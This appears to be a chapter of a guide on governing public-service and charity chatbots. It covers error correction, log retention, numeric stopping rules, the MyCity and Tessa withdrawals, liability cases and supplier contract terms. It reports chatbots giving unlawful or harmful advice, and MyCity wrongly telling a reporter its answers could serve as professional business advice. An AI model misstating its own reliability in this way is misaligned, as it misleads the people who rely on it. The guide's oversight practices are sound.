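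Some live services ask users about outcomes. In the first trial of AI Answers, 22% of users who gave feedback said they no longer needed to phone or visit a government office. This measure is closer to an outcome than a satisfaction score is, but it relies on what people expected at the time, and some may have phoned the following week. The Canada.ca Experience Office could check these responses against later calls, with clients' consent.

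Researchers have measured outcomes where good records already existed. In the trial of algorithmic support for child-protection workers described earlier, they could count hospital admissions for injuries because hospitals routinely record them. A benefits agency has comparable records of hearing requests, payments and closed cases. To link chats to these records, Denise's county could offer each client a reference number at the end of a chat and ask her to enter it on the hearing form.

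## Correcting errors and withdrawing a tool

Suppose the caseworker who takes Denise's late appeal on 14 April asks why she waited, and she shows him the chatbot's answer. The chatbot has been live since 1 January, and about 20 clients a month have received the same reply. The county now has to help Denise and find about 70 other people.

### What to do after confirming a serious error

1. Stop that type of answer. The county switches answers about appeals to approved text within the hour. First, someone saves a copy of the conversation, the chatbot's settings and its documents, because a hasty repair can destroy the evidence of what went wrong.
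2. Find the other clients who received it. The chatbot words its answers differently each time, so staff search for conversations about appeals in which it used the page on hearings.
3. Correct them, starting with those who still have time. A client whose benefits stop on 30 April can keep them if staff reach her this week.
4. Repair the loss. Under federal SNAP rules, a household with good cause for missing the notice period gets its benefits back while it waits for the hearing. If the county accepts its own chatbot's answer as good cause, Denise gets her April payment two weeks late and the next two on time.
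5. Record the cause. "The AI made a mistake" is too vague to act on. The county should name the page that the search missed, and add the earlier deadline to the page on hearings, since people who never use the chatbot also read it.
6. Retest. Indiana ran the same 50 questions after each model upgrade of its Ask Indiana chatbot, according to StateTech (2026). That makes versions easy to compare, but even 50 right answers leave a possible error rate of about 6%.
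7. Decide whether to resume. Someone other than the developer should make this decision, and may conclude that approved text should stay for good.

A charity cannot restore a client's benefits, but it can give her a letter confirming what its tool told her and help her ask for more time.

Finland may soon make parts of this procedure a legal duty. The Government's *Regeringens proposition till riksdagen med förslag till lag om ändring av lagen* (2026) would require public authorities to act immediately when automated advice contains an error that could endanger clients' rights. They would also have to document the main steps and name the people responsible. The planned start date is 1 January 2027.

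### What to log and how long to keep it

The county can't find the 70 clients without records of their conversations. But the same records could expose a client who asked about leaving a violent partner, or one who mentioned her immigration status. EU and UK data protection law also forbids organisations from keeping more personal data than they need, or keeping it longer than necessary.

Different records can have different time limits:

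| Record | How long | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Contact details, stored separately and only if the client agrees | 120 days | Reaching her with a correction |
| Full conversation | 120 days | Finding who received a wrong answer |
| Type of question, answer, date, language, model version and source pages, without personal details | Two years | Finding the cause; comparing versions |

The 120 days cover the 90 days a client has to appeal, plus a month for staff to discover an error. A tool that counts as high-risk in the EU would need a longer limit, because its logs must be kept for at least six months. The chatbot can ask for contact details with a specific question, such as "May we contact you if we find a mistake in this answer?" A correction sent by text message should say only that the county has an update, in case someone else reads the client's phone.

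Some clients will decline. The county can still reach many of them by using its case records to write to every household whose benefits have stopped since January and that asked for a hearing late or not at all. An advice charity usually has no such records, but it can give each conversation a reference number and publish the numbers of the conversations it has corrected, so that clients can check for theirs without identifying themselves.

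### A stopping rule with numbers

The procedure above deals with one type of answer. The county also needs to decide in advance when to switch off the whole chatbot, because the managers who launched it will be reluctant to do so later. Its rule might look like this:

| What happens | What the county does | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Staff confirm one answer that could cost someone income, a home or their safety | Replaces that type of answer with approved text or a person | One hour |
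| The same serious error returns after a repair, or serious errors appear on three types of question within 30 days | Switches off the whole chatbot | Same day |
| More than 38 of 385 randomly chosen answers in a month are wrong or incomplete | Adds no topics and looks for the cause; switches off the chatbot if the next month's sample also exceeds 38 | Five working days to find the cause |
| The supplier changes the model without notice | Shows approved text on high-risk topics until a retest is complete | Same day |
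| Staff fall two weeks behind on reviews or call backs | Switches off the topics that depend on them | Same day |

A topic returns after 300 independent tests, spread across every language the chatbot offers, produce no serious error. Staff then read every conversation on that topic for a month.

One bad answer is enough to switch off a topic because doing so affects few clients. If answers about appeals are switched off for a week, about six clients see approved text instead. Switching off the whole chatbot affects far more people, so the limit for ordinary errors allows for chance. A chatbot with a true error rate of 8% would exceed 38 errors in about 7% of months, while one with a rate of 13% would do so in about 96%.

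The person on duty must be able to apply the first two rows without asking permission. If a benefits expert can't decide within a working day whether an answer is wrong, the county should treat it as wrong.

### MyCity: 22 months between exposure and withdrawal

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in autumn 2023 to answer business owners' questions. On 29 March 2024, the news organisations The Markup and THE CITY reported that it was giving unlawful advice. It said that employers could take a cut of workers' tips, that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers, and that shops could refuse cash. Much of the harm would have fallen on workers and tenants, who might never see the chatbot or its disclaimer.

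The city kept the chatbot online and strengthened the disclaimer. The page now called the chatbot a beta product and told visitors not to use its responses as legal or professional advice, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence*. When a reporter asked the chatbot whether it could be used for professional business advice, it answered yes. On 3 April it was still giving new unlawful advice, including that an employer may fire a worker who complains about sexual harassment (Offenhartz, 2024, *New York City's AI chatbot has been telling businesses to break the law*).

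City officials argued that the site clearly labelled the chatbot as a pilot, urged users to check its answers, and had already given thousands of people accurate information, according to Engadget (2024). Mayor Eric Adams admitted that some answers were wrong but said that finding faults in public use was normal, telling reporters, "Anyone that knows technology knows this is how it's done." Julia Stoyanovich, who directs New York University's Center for Responsible AI, called this approach "reckless and irresponsible".

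Adams was right that public use reveals errors that tests miss, but that doesn't explain why the chatbot kept answering questions about wages and housing after the city knew it got them wrong. Adams described the alternative as running away from the technology altogether. The city could have switched off a few topics while it fixed the answers.

The city improved some answers and appeared to limit what the chatbot would discuss, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). In March 2025, however, the city widened the chatbot's scope from business questions to general city services, including childcare and cash assistance, so it also became a tool for social-service clients.

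The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report* on the MyCity system (2025) then disputed the city's figures. The city claimed accuracy above 95%, but it had counted only questions with recorded answers. Counting all the questions people asked gave 84.8% to 92.7% for August 2025. The auditors also found that 50 of 70 user ratings from July and August were negative, while the city put negative feedback at about 2.25% of all responses. Both sides may have been counting the same 50 ratings, since 50 is about 2.3% of the roughly 2,200 questions asked in those months.

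In their tests, the auditors found that small changes in wording could determine whether a user got an answer. The chatbot had nothing useful for "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old", but gave a detailed reply when the auditors put the same words in a more standard order. They warned that this problem could particularly affect people with learning disabilities or limited English, and recommended structured attempts to make the chatbot fail. In a reply that the New York City Comptroller published with the audit, the city said it already did this, but the only record it supplied was a one-page summary from 2023.

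The county's stopping rule would have applied at four points:

| Date | What had happened | What the rule would have required |
|---|---|---|
| 29 March 2024 | Unlawful advice on tips, vouchers and cash | Switch off the whole chatbot that day |
| 3 April 2024 | More unlawful advice, on dismissals | Keep it off until each topic passes 300 tests |
| March 2025 | The city added general services | Test the new topics before opening them |
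| August 2025 | Up to 15% of questions without an accurate answer, by the auditors' count | Find the cause within five working days; switch off if the next month is no better |

The city removed the chatbot only after Zohran Mamdani became mayor. In January 2026, while looking for savings to close a budget gap, he called it "functionally unusable" and said it cost about half a million dollars. By 4 February the city had taken it down and posted a notice that the beta test had ended.

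### Tessa: a change the charity says it never approved

Tessa, the chatbot that the US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) withdrew in 2023, began as a scripted tool. University researchers wrote its replies and tested it in a clinical trial. NEDA put it on its website in February 2022 for people at risk of an eating disorder, and the company Cass ran it free of charge.

Later that year, Cass added generative AI to its chatbots, including Tessa. Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, confirmed this in The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023) and said the contract allowed it. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said nobody had consulted the charity and that it believed Tessa was still running on the original script. Both sides agree on what changed, but outsiders can't tell whether Cass was entitled to make the change without seeing the contract.

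NEDA knew that Tessa had given bad advice before. In October 2022 it passed on screenshots from another eating-disorder charity, in which Tessa urged a user to choose "healthy" snacks over crisps, according to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023). Cass removed the text. Rauws said it came from the script, but a leader of the research team denied that her team had written it. Rauws also said that in early 2023 NEDA reported an unsuitable answer from the generative feature, but Thompson said she didn't know which incident he meant. Even if he is right, NEDA could have reported the answer without realising that AI had written it.

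At the end of May, Sharon Maxwell, who had recovered from an eating disorder, asked Tessa how it supported people like her. It recommended losing one to two pounds a week and cutting 500 to 1,000 calories a day. NEDA took Tessa offline within 24 hours of receiving her screenshots and said Tessa would stay offline until NEDA and the researchers had revalidated all its content.

Cass found about 25 unhealthy messages among the 25,000 exchanged that weekend, according to The Wall Street Journal's *A Chatbot Was Designed to Help Prevent Eating Disorders* (2023). That is 0.1%, so Tessa would have kept running under a rule based only on the overall error rate. Under the county's first row, Tessa would have stopped giving advice on food in October 2022. If Rauws's account of early 2023 is accurate and the second error was also about diet, the whole tool would have closed under the next row, months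 before Maxwell tried it.

NEDA was also closing its human helpline. WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot* describes a recording in which NEDA's board chair told staff in March to expect "a transition to Tessa" around 1 June. Thompson later said that the two decisions were separate. Either way, people who had relied on the helpline lost it just as the chatbot went offline. A provider shouldn't close a human service until it knows how it would serve clients if the tool were withdrawn.

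### Who is responsible for a wrong answer

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot said. The Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this, holding that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether it comes from a chatbot or an ordinary page. The chatbot had linked to a page with the correct rule, but the tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a site against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. A year earlier, the airline had admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading and made a note to update it, but had not refunded the passenger.

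Other providers can't assume that the same reasoning applies to them. The airline owed a duty of care because of its commercial relationship with the passenger, but a client of a benefits agency or charity usually pays nothing. The tribunal also didn't decide whether contract terms could have protected Air Canada, because the airline never produced them.

No comparable ruling on a chatbot run by a public body or charity has come to light, though one may exist. Governments may have more legal protection than companies when they give wrong advice, although a New York official said the Air Canada error "can't happen to government". In the United States, the *Richmond* decision would be a serious obstacle to a claim for federal benefits based on such advice. In Canada, a Federal Court judge held in 2024 that the tax agency's Taxpayer Bill of Rights was only a service pledge without legal force,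 according to Western Standard. Courts in Finland have disagreed on whether official advice is an exercise of public authority, which affects whether a client can recover a purely financial loss. The Finnish Government's bill left those rules unchanged.

Charities have less protection than governments in some countries. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964), Britain's highest court accepted that free advice can create a duty of care when someone reasonably relies on it. The bank in that case was not liable because it had disclaimed responsibility. A disclaimer may therefore help a charity in court even if it doesn't help the client.

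### What a small charity needs in its contract

A client will usually complain to the charity whose name is on the chatbot. The charity can correct the error only if its supplier cooperates, so it should ask for terms like these and have a lawyer adapt them:

| Term | Proposed wording |
|---|---|
| Notice of changes | The supplier will give 30 days' written notice before changing the model, instructions, search or safety filters, and will state whether the tool can generate its own answers. No change will reach clients until the charity agrees in writing. |
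| Access to logs | The charity can view and export every conversation, with the model version and sources. The supplier will report any harmful answer within 24 hours, including errors that other customers find in the same software. |
| Switching off | The charity's staff can switch off any topic or the whole tool at any hour, without the supplier's help and without penalty. Clients will then see the charity's own text. |
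| Repair | The supplier will help to find affected clients, and will pay for losses caused by a change it did not announce. |

The notice clause needs an exception for urgent security fixes, which the supplier should report the same day. Some suppliers run one version for all their customers and can't delay an update for a single charity. In that case, the charity can switch off the tool's riskiest topics until it has retested them. The repair clause will probably be the hardest to obtain, especially for a free service like Tessa. The charity should insist on the off switch, because that works even when the supplier breaks its other promises.

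The charity can also use its regular retests to check that the supplier is keeping to the notice clause. This works particularly well with a scripted chatbot, because any sentence that isn't in the approved script shows that something has changed.
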